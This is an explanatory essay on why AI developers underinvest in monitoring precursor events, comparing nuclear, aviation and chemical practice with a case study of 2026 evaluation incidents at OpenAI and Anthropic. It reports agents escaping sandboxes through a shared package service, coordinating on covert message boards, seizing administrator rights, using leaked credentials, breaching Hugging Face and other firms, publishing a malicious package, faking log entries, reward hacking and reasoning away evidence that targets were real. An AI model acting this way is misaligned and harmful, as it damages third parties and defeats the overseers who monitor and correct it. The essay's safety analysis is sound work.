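# Why AI Developers Underinvest in Monitoring Precursor Events, and How to Change It

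## What is a precursor event, and what does monitoring one involve?

A precursor event is an event that harms no one but completes at least one of the steps that lead to a serious accident. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and chemical manufacturing have collected and studied such events for decades, because serious accidents in those industries are too rare to learn much from and too harmful to wait for. AI developers now face a similar problem. Many of their products are agents, which are AI models that use tools such as a browser or a command line to pursue a task over many steps. An agent produces many small anomalies as it works, and a few of them are precursor events.

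The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) grew out of a workshop of specialists from aerospace, aviation, chemicals, health care and nuclear power. Its committee started from the observation that after the loss of two space shuttles, the Three Mile Island reactor accident and the Concorde crash, investigators found earlier indicators, missed signals and dismissed alerts. The committee also cautioned that hindsight makes precursors look much easier to spot than they are, because after an accident people tend to believe that anyone watching should have seen it coming. How well precursors predict accidents is a separate, disputed question.

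### The terms, applied to an invented case

Suppose a company asks an agent to summarise last quarter's sales and runs it in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep the agent away from other systems. The sales file is missing, so the agent tries to fetch a copy from an outside server, but a network block stops it. It tries other routes and finds that a server intended only for installing software lets its traffic out. Through that server it reaches another firm's storage system, guesses a weak password and copies a file that looks right.

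The missing file is only a condition, because files go missing every day and an agent can simply report the gap and stop. The refused connection is the first precursor event, since nobody has been harmed but the agent has taken a step towards an intrusion. The network block is a safeguard, which is anything that can stop a chain of events before harm, whether software, an alarm or a human check. Once the agent finds the open route, there is very little left to stop it from reaching someone else's computers. If an engineer happens to look at the screen and kills the run at that moment, the event is a near miss, meaning a precursor event in which harm was close and only luck or a last safeguard prevented it. If nobody does, the agent enters the other firm's system, and the event is an incident, meaning one that caused actual harm or a breach.

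Leading indicators track conditions that come before accidents, such as the number of refused connections per thousand runs, or the share of weekly tests in which the network block held. Lagging indicators track harm already done, such as intrusions, outages and cleanup costs. If a company's agents have hit the block four hundred times but have not yet found the open route, its leading indicators are worrying even though its lagging indicators show no harm.

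### Where definitions part ways

The National Academy of Engineering committee chose a broad definition of precursors, "the conditions, events, and sequences that precede and lead up to accidents", so even the missing file would qualify. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Accident Sequence Precursor Program uses a much narrower one, selecting reactor events for which the probability of core damage, given the event, exceeds one in a million. Applying this threshold requires a quantitative model of how the plant can fail. The committee warned that a precise definition may be impossible for new or immature technologies, and AI agents seem to be an example.

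Chemical plants use the term "near miss" broadly. The definition in the Process Improvement Institute's *Proven Approach to Investigating Near Misses* covers any unplanned sequence of events that could have caused harm if conditions had been different or if the sequence had continued. The refused connection clearly meets this definition. Process Safety Beacon's *Near-misses predict future incidents* uses the term even more broadly, and its examples include an out-of-date operating procedure and a pallet of raw materials left on a dock for several days.

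Definitions in AI differ mainly on whether harm must have happened. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, Perset and Aranda (2024) drafted definitions for the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. They define an "AI incident" as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that "could plausibly lead" to such harm is an "AI hazard", a category that includes near misses. The European Union's AI Act defines only a "serious incident". In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) interpret that definition as based mainly on harm that has happened and as excluding near misses.

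The AI Incident Database, a public archive that takes submissions from anyone, counts both harm and near harm. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) limits near harm to cases where something outside the system prevented the harm, so a built-in safeguard working as designed does not normally qualify. In the guide's example, it is near harm when a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not when the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down.

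The invented case comes out differently under each scheme:

| Step | Term used here | OECD | EU AI Act | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File is missing | Condition | Neither incident nor hazard | Not a serious incident | No entry |
| Network block refuses a connection | Precursor event | Hazard, if harm was plausible | Not a serious incident | Usually no incident, because a built-in safeguard worked |
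| Agent finds an open route; an engineer happens to stop it | Near miss | Hazard | Not a serious incident | Near harm, if a public source documents it |
| Agent enters another firm's system | Incident | Incident, if one of the listed harms follows | Serious incident only if the consequences meet the legal test | Incident, if a public source alleges harm |

Under the European wording, a company could pass through the first three steps and have no serious incident to report, though laws elsewhere set different thresholds. The OECD scheme has a category for these events but few ways to find them. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a system in which language models sort about 1,000 AI-related news events a day into incidents, hazards and unrelated matters. Such a system would miss a refused connection recorded only in a private log. The OECD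 acknowledges that its monitor probably captures only a subset of what happens, and it is developing a way for people to report events directly.

The database's rule is sensible, since without it every refused login might count as near harm. But it means the archive cannot show how often a safeguard alone prevented harm. The archive also covers only incidents that become public. In an early set of 100 incidents that the AI Incident Database classified, 41 had caused harm, 15 were near misses and 44 were unclear. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and less than 1% did major harm. The two collections use different definitions, so the percentages are not exactly comparable. But hospital staff can report what they see at work, whether or not it becomes public,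 and that alone could account for much of the difference.

In the invented case, the open route existed before any agent found it. Wei and Heim call this kind of flaw an issue, and they trace a path from a hazard in the system, to a situation that exposes it to the outside world, to a near miss or a harm event. The AI Incident Database also files issues separately from incidents. For example, small changes to street signs can fool image-recognition software, but the database did not count this finding as an incident because nobody had yet exploited the weakness. A company that logs only what its agents do will miss an issue until an agent runs into it.

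### From a log entry to a repair

Airlines, nuclear operators and chemical companies run formal systems for handling near misses. *Near-miss management systems and observability-in-depth* (Gnoni and Saleh, 2017) describes these systems as important safety tools in industries with major hazards. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

The National Academy of Engineering committee wrote that a precursor programme must identify possible threats in advance, detect and filter precursors as they occur, prioritise them, find their causes and make corrections. In *Near-miss incident management in the chemical process industry* (2003), Phimister and colleagues used more than 100 interviews at 20 chemical and pharmaceutical facilities to build a seven-stage framework that a site can use to look for weaknesses in its own programme. For an AI developer, the work involves six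 tasks: recording, detecting, triaging, investigating, fixing and sharing.

**Record.** The refused connection has to leave a record that includes the task, the agent's commands and the permissions it held, so that someone can reconstruct the event later. Coverage, the share of its activity that an organisation monitors, limits every later step. Older industries rely heavily on people to report events, and the National Academy of Engineering committee listed the reasons they don't, including fear of blame, reluctance to report a colleague, worry about liability and lack of time. Automatic logging avoids some of these problems but has others. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the memory systems of current agents may not preserve enough for an investigator to trace what happened, and that logging users' data raises privacy concerns.

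**Detect.** Someone or something must then pick the entry out as unusual. Sidhu and colleagues describe how AI providers do this in layers: fast filters screen what goes into and out of a model, slower classifiers re-examine whatever the filters flag, and periodic reviews search the accumulated logs for patterns that both have missed. But in a study they cite of failures in generative AI cloud services, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. The National Academy of Engineering committee had already observed that automatic surveillance in other industries generally catches only clear signals that engineers know can lead to accidents. A refused connection is more ambiguous, because it looks like an ordinary network error unless someone has first written down how the agent should normally operate.

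**Triage** means deciding which warnings get attention when there is too little time for all of them. If the threshold is too low, false alarms swamp the reviewers, who may come to regard the whole system as worthless. A high threshold keeps them from seeing events that nobody anticipated. As a partial solution, the National Academy of Engineering committee suggested that even a strict system may need a way to admit new and unexpected events that someone judges to be severe.

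**Investigating** a precursor is in some ways easier than investigating an accident. The National Academy of Engineering committee observed that the system is usually intact and witnesses are more willing to talk. In the invented case, an engineer could run the task again in the same sandbox. Interpreting a precursor is harder, because it is evidence of danger, since something went wrong, and also of safety, since no accident followed. Two competent engineers can disagree about whether the same refused connection calls for any action.

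**Fix.** The company closes the open route and tests that it stays closed. Managers resist this step more than they would after an accident, since nobody can prove that the repair prevented anything. A repair can also make a system more dangerous, and the National Academy of Engineering committee cited work on safety improvements that did so.

Monitoring a precursor event also involves sharing what was learned, because other organisations may be vulnerable to the same accident. About a year and a half before the Three Mile Island accident, operators at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio misread the signals from a stuck relief valve but halted the sequence in time. According to the National Academy of Engineering committee, the plant's managers documented the event and learned from it but told nobody outside. A valve stuck in the same way then helped to confuse the operators at Three Mile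 Island. In aviation, a United Airlines crew misunderstood an approach to Dulles Airport near Washington in the autumn of 1974 and narrowly missed a mountain. United did every other monitoring task well, but it alerted only its own pilots. Six weeks later the crew of TWA Flight 514, who had no way of knowing about the near miss, made a similar mistake and hit the same mountain, killing everyone on board.

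Each event must pass through all six tasks in turn, so their success rates multiply. If, for illustration, each task deals properly with 80% of the events that reach it, then 0.8⁶, or about 26%, of precursor events end in a repair that others hear about. If warnings outgrow the staff and triage handles only 15%, the figure drops to 0.8⁵ × 0.15, or about 5%. Perfect detection would raise it only to about 6%, and perhaps less, because it would send more warnings to reviewers who already cannot keep up. This calculation is too pessimistic where triage is skilled, since a good reviewer discards the least dangerous events first. But it shows how a company can spend heavily on monitoring software and gain very little safety.

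### What "underinvestment" can mean

Saying that developers underinvest in this work implies that the benefits of spending more would exceed the cost. The National Academy of Engineering committee firmly believed that precursor programmes often pay for themselves, but it knew of no comprehensive cost-benefit analysis that showed this. "Underinvest" also covers separate shortfalls that need different remedies, and an outsider who knew only the number of accidents could not tell them apart.

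Some events never enter any record. In the invented case, the network block might drop the connection without logging it. Poor definitions also keep events out of the record. The National Academy of Engineering committee cites an example from Phimister and colleagues in which chemical workers noticed events that management would have wanted to hear about, but did not report them because they fell outside the programme's stated definition of a near miss. The remedy is wider coverage or a better definition.

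Other events are recorded but never examined. The refused connection, for example, is one line among millions in a log. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary reports from people who work in American aviation, received about 2,900 reports a month in the early 2000s. According to figures quoted by the National Academy of Engineering committee, it had the resources to log only 15 to 20% of them. The system needed more analysts or a better way of choosing what they read, and more reporting would not have solved the problem.

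The hardest failure to excuse is examining an event and then not acting on it. An engineer might read the log, find the open route and file a request to close it, only for the request to be put off until after a product launch. The loss of the space shuttle Columbia followed this pattern. Cameras had recorded insulating foam striking the orbiter on 65 of the 79 missions for which pictures existed, and NASA had monitored and analysed the strikes but kept flying without fixing the problem. After a similar strike in 1988, NASA had inspected the orbiter with some care. In 1993 two outside risk analysts, Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck, judged a fatal burn-through from such a strike likely enough to deserve attention. Drawing on the accident inquiry, the National Academy of Engineering committee noted that by 2003 engineers and managers had come to see falling foam as inevitable, and as either unlikely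 to endanger the shuttle or an acceptable risk.

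## What warnings did OpenAI and Anthropic have before their models broke into real systems in 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. The tests were cybersecurity evaluations, which measure how well a model can attack software. Both companies had switched off safeguards that ship with their products so they could see what the models could do without them. Some of OpenAI's staff had noticed precursor events more than six weeks before the worst break-in. Anthropic's staff learned of theirs only by going back through old logs.

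### OpenAI, May to July

Most of the dates come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. OpenAI's agents worked in sandboxes with little or no internet access, but many of them shared an internal service that supplied software packages. On 8 May, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that was unintentionally impossible, because it depended on online files the agent could not open. The agent tried to reach the internet through the package service, failed, and accidentally left a file there. On 12 May, an agent in another run needed a missing protein database and deliberately posted a note on the service asking any agent with the file to upload it. The next day, other agents began finding such notes and adding their own, and the service became a message board.

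By 26 May, agents had used the service to get onto the internet. Others, working through a controlled web connection, used strangers' leaked credentials to set up their own space on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July breach. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw several cases of forbidden internet access. In its report, OpenAI does not say whom the team told or what, if anything, anyone did in response.

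A month later, on 26 June, agents went much further and gained administrator rights over the package service. They were running in an evaluation called ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The next day, a security tool raised an alert about a scan of OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and found that its agents were using the package service to post messages to each other and to get into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

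It continued for another week, until the agents' traffic overwhelmed the package service and it went down late on 4 July. This time OpenAI moved quickly. On 5 July responders found an administrator account that no employee had created, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By the end of 6 July they had closed the routes they knew about and reported the underlying flaw to the service's developer. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI's responders had identified the message board eight days earlier, but the company concedes that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know it existed, or did not see why it mattered.

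Agents got back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described this as a second undetected breakout, two days after the clean-up. Agents built a new message board the same day. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

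OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was happening. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether any of OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI discovered its own role after an alert on 19 July about the agents' activity inside its systems. Staff began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours after the alert. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and the two companies worked out that they were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model that had done most of the damage.

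OpenAI responded more strongly as the consequences for OpenAI grew. It has described no response in May, when agents were already getting onto the internet. It investigated the alert of 27 June but did not call a halt. When the outage took away a tool that researchers needed, OpenAI made repairs within two days, and after the breach of another company it brought in executives, outside lawyers and the security firm CrowdStrike. Part of this pattern has an innocent explanation, because the responders on 5 July had clearer evidence of a takeover than OpenAI says the responders on 27 June had. But the agents had held administrator rights since 26 June, and responders found the evidence while trying to restore a broken service.

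The delay also did damage that fixing the service could not undo, because OpenAI trained the research model during the weeks when the message board and unauthorised internet access were available. When staff later reviewed one of the model's training runs, they found that serious unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply as training went on, and that attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure had also increased. In some cases the training process had rewarded this behaviour, an example of reward hacking (earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend). An earlier response to the May sighting might therefore have changed the model as well as its environment.

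OpenAI employees had also warned about monitoring more broadly. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees emailed top executives months before the incident, worried that nobody was properly monitoring new models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. The newspaper saw the emails, but it relied on the employees' word that no new security measures followed.

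### Anthropic's search of its own logs

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar events. The search began on 23 July and covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day, staff had found three incidents across six runs, the earliest from April, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All three occurred in environments built by an outside firm, Irregular. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. The models had therefore not broken out of anything, and Axios corrected its article *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* on this point.

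In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it during the hour or so it was available, and Claude used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application, then concluded that the target was real and stopped.

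Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic could initially reach had detected anything, so a developer that relied on complaints from victims would have learned nothing from these two.

The transcripts, however, contained warnings in plain English. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system it was attacking was real. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet was real, but then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. Nobody at either company read these lines at the time. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its monitoring work that spring had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It watched some high-risk evaluations live, but generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts.

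Sampling is a poor way to find events this rare. Anthropic does not say how large its sample was, but a random 1% of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six bad runs (1 − 0.99⁶). A 10% sample would have had about a 47% chance, and the reviewer would still have had to recognise the problem.

Even the July search was incomplete, because the AI agent used to find the relevant transcripts overlooked a set that also had internet access. Staff discovered the gap in August while gathering material for outside investigators. The overlooked transcripts included a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task. This incident happened in January, three months before the earliest case Anthropic had known of. Anthropic reported in September that it had then widened the search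 to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude seemed to believe it was in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models pursued their task recklessly and showed biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing. It based this conclusion partly on experiments in which staff reran the models from chosen points in the transcripts. Mythos 5 behaved much the same when given clearer evidence that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

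In July, Anthropic said it was cautiously optimistic, partly because the research model had stopped its attack. But when staff later reran the model, it usually continued the attack, so the first result may have been luck.

The right fix depends on which explanation is correct. If the cause was an open connection, closing it is enough. If the models tend to explain away signs of danger, any flaw in a test environment is a hazard, and so is a monitor that relies on what a model writes. Anthropic tested new monitors that read the models' reasoning after a run and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

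### Where each warning was lost

Some of these warnings never entered a record, some went unexamined, and others led to no adequate action.

| Warning | What happened to it | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: files and notes on the package service, from 20 April | No sign that staff noticed until about 26 May | Not examined |
| OpenAI: message board and forbidden internet access, about 26 May | A team saw both, with no known response | Not acted on |
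| OpenAI: network scan, 27 June | Responders traced it and let the run continue | Not acted on |
| OpenAI: outage, 4 July | Staff repaired the service, but leaders overlooked the agents' communication | Acted on in part |
| OpenAI: worsening behaviour during training | Staff measured it only after the breach | Not examined |
| OpenAI: employees' emails | Executives put the schedule first, by the employees' account | Not acted on |
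| Anthropic: open connection in Irregular's environments | Neither company knew about it | Not recorded |
| Anthropic: models writing that their targets were real | The lines stayed in unread transcripts | Not examined |
| Anthropic: milder recklessness in earlier models | Anthropic published it but had no test for this situation | Acted on in part |

The last row needs explanation. Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about each model's behaviour, had already described less serious versions of both problems. For example, Claude Mythos Preview had used low-level access to search for user credentials. But Anthropic had never tested a model on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved without going out of bounds. Mythos Preview was still in training in February, so its card could not have helped with the January incident,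 though the card came before Mythos 5.

OpenAI's own report, published in August, suggests that its failure to act on warnings mattered more than its failure to notice them. One team had seen the message board by about 26 May, and another had traced it on 27 June. Better logs would not have changed either outcome. OpenAI lacked a rule about which events must stop a run and a reliable way for one team's findings to reach the people in charge, and it has since promised both. Earlier coverage had focused on the failure to notice, with The Philadelphia Inquirer writing on 10 August that staff had missed the agents' behaviour for weeks. Detection was also weak. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published in October 2026, reported gaps in the system OpenAI had been using in July to watch its internal agents.

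Anthropic's main problem was failing to read the evidence it already had. When its staff did notice a precursor, they were sometimes willing to sacrifice progress to address it. In February, they discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after seeing signs of reward hacking. But human reviewers also dismissed some of the monitors' correct warnings about flawed training environments.

### Who has checked these accounts

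OpenAI investigated itself, and CrowdStrike validated key findings. OpenAI also invited METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Two METR staff and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning, and a copy of the main message board. They also spoke in some depth with nine researchers. METR took no payment, but it accepted computing credits and used roughly $400,000 worth of them.

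The terms limited what the visitors could establish. OpenAI set the period at 26 June to 13 July and agreed seven questions with them, mostly about the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. Almost every transcript they read dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation, so no outsider has published a check on what the internal team did in May, or on why the on-call staff let the run continue in June. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not confirm its contents.

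OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR said it knew of no important redaction that the text did not disclose. The investigators had so much material that they had to rely heavily on AI agents to analyze it, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The attacking agents had deliberately faked entries in more than 7% of the transcripts. The fakes METR found were small and obvious experiments, but a developer cannot assume that an agent's log accurately records what the agent did.

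The Decoder reports that a fuller inquiry, as METR describes it, would require the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts or environments, and interviews with staff, and could take weeks or months. At OpenAI, the investigators could not run the main model, which the company had locked away. Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader on paper. It lasts eight weeks at first, can be extended, covers transcripts from outside the dates of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information.

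*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI left out the instructions it gave the agents, which makes it harder to judge how far the set-up encouraged the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve internal documents. The attorneys general may eventually learn more about May and June than METR could, because they can compel a company to hand over its records.

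### Could staff have known at the time?

OpenAI wrote that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. A cybersecurity evaluation requires a model to attack systems, so a network scan on 27 June may have looked like routine test activity at the time. Similar alerts may have been common and nearly always harmless, but there is no public count of how many were harmless.

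The missing number matters because stopping a run is worthwhile only if the chance of a breach is greater than the cost of stopping divided by the cost of the breach. Suppose, for illustration, that a pause costs $100,000 and would prevent a breach costing $20 million. The threshold is then 0.5%, or one breach per 200 such alerts. Letting the run continue was reasonable if OpenAI's staff had already cleared several thousand similar alerts without harm, but clearing only ten would have given them no grounds for believing that the risk was below the threshold.

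Anthropic's wide search is the nearest thing to a public base rate, but the rate depends heavily on which runs count as similar. The four incidents involved seven runs among 9.2 million flagged transcripts, or about one in 1.3 million. This is at most weak evidence in favour of the on-call staff, because something as ordinary as a web address was enough to flag a transcript, and responders at OpenAI had much more evidence than that. Among the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's narrower first search, the rate was about one in 23,500. Neither figure includes near misses, because Anthropic reported only whether it had found further cases as severe as the four.

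The objection largely excuses whoever overlooked the events of 8 May, when one agent failed to reach the internet and left a stray file. It is much weaker for 27 June, because by the time the on-call staff gave their advice, responders had established that agents were communicating through a service meant for something else and using it to move through the network. That alert should be compared with others that led to a similar finding, and there were probably far fewer of those.

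The argument that the warnings were clear only in hindsight is weakest for the restart on 7 July. By then, agents had taken over one of OpenAI's own servers, which was an incident rather than a precursor. In the company's defence, staff had closed the known routes, and the agents went on to exploit a flaw that nobody had known about. But the agents had spent weeks looking for a way out, so staff could have expected them to look again, even without predicting the particular flaw.

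Staff could also have checked why the agents were looking. Both early episodes in May and at least two of Anthropic's incidents began with a task that an agent could not complete. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The share of tasks that no model has ever solved is a leading indicator, and a developer can estimate it from earlier attempts without waiting for an alert.

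OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the company expanded that monitoring after the breach, and its report does not include a false alarm rate. It would be more useful for OpenAI to disclose how many alerts in May and June staff traced to agents acting outside their sandboxes, and what happened after each alert.

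## Do precursors predict serious accidents?

Suppose a developer runs an agent 10,000 times in a sandbox without a serious accident. If each run independently has the same probability p of an accident, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the accident rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If customers then run the agent a million times a month, the sandbox record is compatible with anywhere from zero to about 300 accidents a month.

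Precursor events can give a better estimate. Suppose that the agent got past the first safeguard in 40 of the 10,000 runs, a rate of 0.004, and that in separate tests the second safeguard failed 1 time in 50, a rate of 0.02. Multiplying the two gives 0.00008 accidents per run, or one in 12,500. At a million runs a month, there would be about 80 accidents a month. A developer with this accident rate would still have a 45% chance of completing 10,000 runs without an accident, so the clean record was weak evidence of safety.

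Most of the new information comes from the tests of the second safeguard. The 40 breaches without an accident show, with 95% confidence, only that the second safeguard fails less than about 7% of the time. Multiplying that by the breach rate of 0.004 gives an upper limit on the accident rate of roughly 3 in 10,000 again. A precise estimate also requires many tests. One failure in 50 tests is compatible with true failure rates from 0.05% to 11%, which puts the accident rate anywhere from about 2 in a million runs to 4 in 10,000. A hundred failures in 5,000 tests would narrow the safeguard's failure rate to between 1.6% and 2.4%. A developer that logs breaches carefully but rarely tests its remaining safeguards therefore still knows little about its accident risk.

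### When failures are not independent

The multiplication assumes that the second safeguard fails as often against agents that have gotten past the first as it did in the tests. This independence assumption is doubtful because an agent that gets past one safeguard is probably more capable or persistent than average, and a single configuration mistake can disable both. If the second safeguard fails 1 time in 15 against these agents, the accident rate is about 0.00027 per run, which is more than three times the first estimate and still compatible with the clean record.

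Agents that learn from one another also break the assumption that no run affects another. OpenAI's agents, for example, swapped notes on a message board. If each run has a 0.00008 chance of finding a way through both safeguards, the chance that at least one of 10,000 runs will find it is about 55%. If an agent finds it halfway through the runs and posts it, and half of the later agents copy it, there will be about 2,500 accidents, whereas the simple formula gives 0.8.

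Shared learning also weakens the evidence from a clean record. If the 10,000 runs took place in ten batches of 1,000, each with its own message board, the developer has something closer to ten trials than 10,000. Ten clean batches show only that the chance of a bad batch is below about 26%.

Precursor records can help expose this problem. *The Accident Precursors Project* (National Academy of Engineering, 2004) notes that if two failures tend to happen together, they will appear together in the records more often than predicted by a model that treats them as independent. A developer can check for this by counting how often agents that get past the first safeguard also defeat the second, and comparing that with the second safeguard's failure rate in ordinary tests.

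### How the nuclear industry scores a precursor

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has done this kind of calculation for reactors since 1979. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, explains that the NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor Program could start quickly because the law already required plant operators to report safety failures and departures from their licence conditions. Sattison regards compliance as virtually absolute, because NRC inspectors work permanently at every plant and would notice a missing report, but no AI developer works under comparable scrutiny.

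NRC analysts use event trees, which start with something going wrong, such as a loss of the water that carries heat away from the reactor. The tree branches at each safeguard depending on whether it works, and each path ends in either a safe state or damage to the reactor core. To score a real event, analysts mark the equipment that failed as failed and give the rest its usual chance of failing, even if it worked that day, so that luck does not lower the estimated risk. They then add up the probabilities of all the paths that end in damage. The total is the conditional core damage probability, the chance that an event like this one would have gone on to damage the core.

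Some precursors are faults that cause no immediate harm, such as a backup pump at a nuclear plant that sits broken for months without being needed. Analysts calculate how much such a fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, an event usually counts as a precursor if it scores above one in a million, as an "important" precursor from one in 10,000, and as a "significant" one from one in 1,000. The basic threshold is higher for events such as reactor shutdowns at plants where even a fairly routine loss of cooling equipment scores above one in a million. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) describes a transformer fire that shut down the Waterford reactor in Louisiana. The fire scored 6 in a million, below Waterford's threshold of 18 in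 a million for that kind of event, so it did not count as a precursor.

A much more serious event happened at the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa on 10 August 2020. *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho* (Hunter, 2021) describes how a storm with winds of more than 80 miles an hour damaged all six of the plant's outside power sources. The reactor shut down, and two diesel generators powered the safety equipment until outside power returned about 25 hours later. Debris clogged a strainer in the water system serving one of the generators, and operators had to bypass the strainer. Nobody was hurt, and the core was not damaged.

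Hunter scored the event at 8 in 10,000. The most likely path to core damage, which made up about 35% of the score, would have required both generators to stop, two separate water injection systems to fail, and operators to be unable to restore power within 30 minutes. Without the portable pumps and generators kept on site for emergencies, the score would have been about ten times higher.

The score also depends on a good deal of judgment. The NRC did not yet have suitable reliability data for the portable equipment, so Hunter used the failure rates of permanently installed equipment, multiplied by three. He also dropped a rule in the standard model that assumed core damage if power stayed off for 72 hours. Both choices are reasonable, and the analysis lists them as major sources of uncertainty, but they show how much engineering knowledge an estimate like one in 1,250 requires. For most AI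 agents, nobody has drawn the tree needed to calculate such an estimate.

### From Davis-Besse to Three Mile Island

The programme started a few months too late for the most famous precursor in its files. On the night of 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio was half a year old and running at about 9% power when a false signal closed a valve in its water supply. The NRC's *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1* describes how one of the plant's steam generators then lost its water and stopped removing heat from the reactor coolant. A relief valve opened to release the pressure, and it opened and closed nine times before sticking open.

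Coolant was now escaping, and pressure in the system dropped from 2,255 to 875 pounds per square inch in about 21 minutes, according to another NRC account. An operator shut the reactor down by hand, but the coolant reached its boiling point within six minutes of the shutdown. Meanwhile, the water level in the pressurizer, the tank that controls the system's pressure, rose to its maximum, which made the system look full. It took an operator about 25 minutes to realise that the relief valve was open and to block the leak by closing a second valve.

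On 28 March 1979, the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania also lost its feedwater and had a relief valve stick open. According to *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* (Reyes 2005), the operators misjudged how much coolant they had, turned off the emergency water injection too early and did not find the open valve in time. Water no longer covered the core, which was badly damaged.

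Mike Derivan was the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse in 1977. In *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, he remembers watching television coverage of Three Mile Island and recognising the stuck valve from a diagram. He could not believe that the staff there did not know what had happened at his plant.

The company had reported the Davis-Besse event to the NRC in a document dated 7 October 1977, almost 18 months before Three Mile Island. But the repairs recorded by the NRC suggest that the company had learned only part of the lesson. It began monitoring for false signals, planned extra alarms and installed a relay that had been missing from the valve's control circuit. These equipment changes did not address the misleading water level or the 25 minutes it took to find the leak, which were the parts of the event most relevant to other plants.

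The two events also started differently, since a false signal set off only the first. In both, a valve then stuck open and the crew misread its effects. A precursor can therefore warn of an accident that starts differently, and an organisation that searches its records only for the same trigger will miss the connection.

A precursor programme could have picked out Davis-Besse in time. The NRC's later analysis scored it at 0.07, or about one chance in 14 of core damage. Reyes lists only six events before Three Mile Island with scores of 0.01 or more, and two of those scored higher than Davis-Besse. One was a fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama in 1975. Six events over almost a decade is few enough for a regulator to investigate each one thoroughly and tell every operator what it found.

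However, analysts calculated those scores after the Three Mile Island accident, and the early ones used failure rates from 1969 to 1979, a period that includes the accident. Even a score of 0.07 means that 93 of every 100 such events would end without core damage, so an engineer who predicted in 1977 that the next stuck valve would cause no serious harm would probably have been right.

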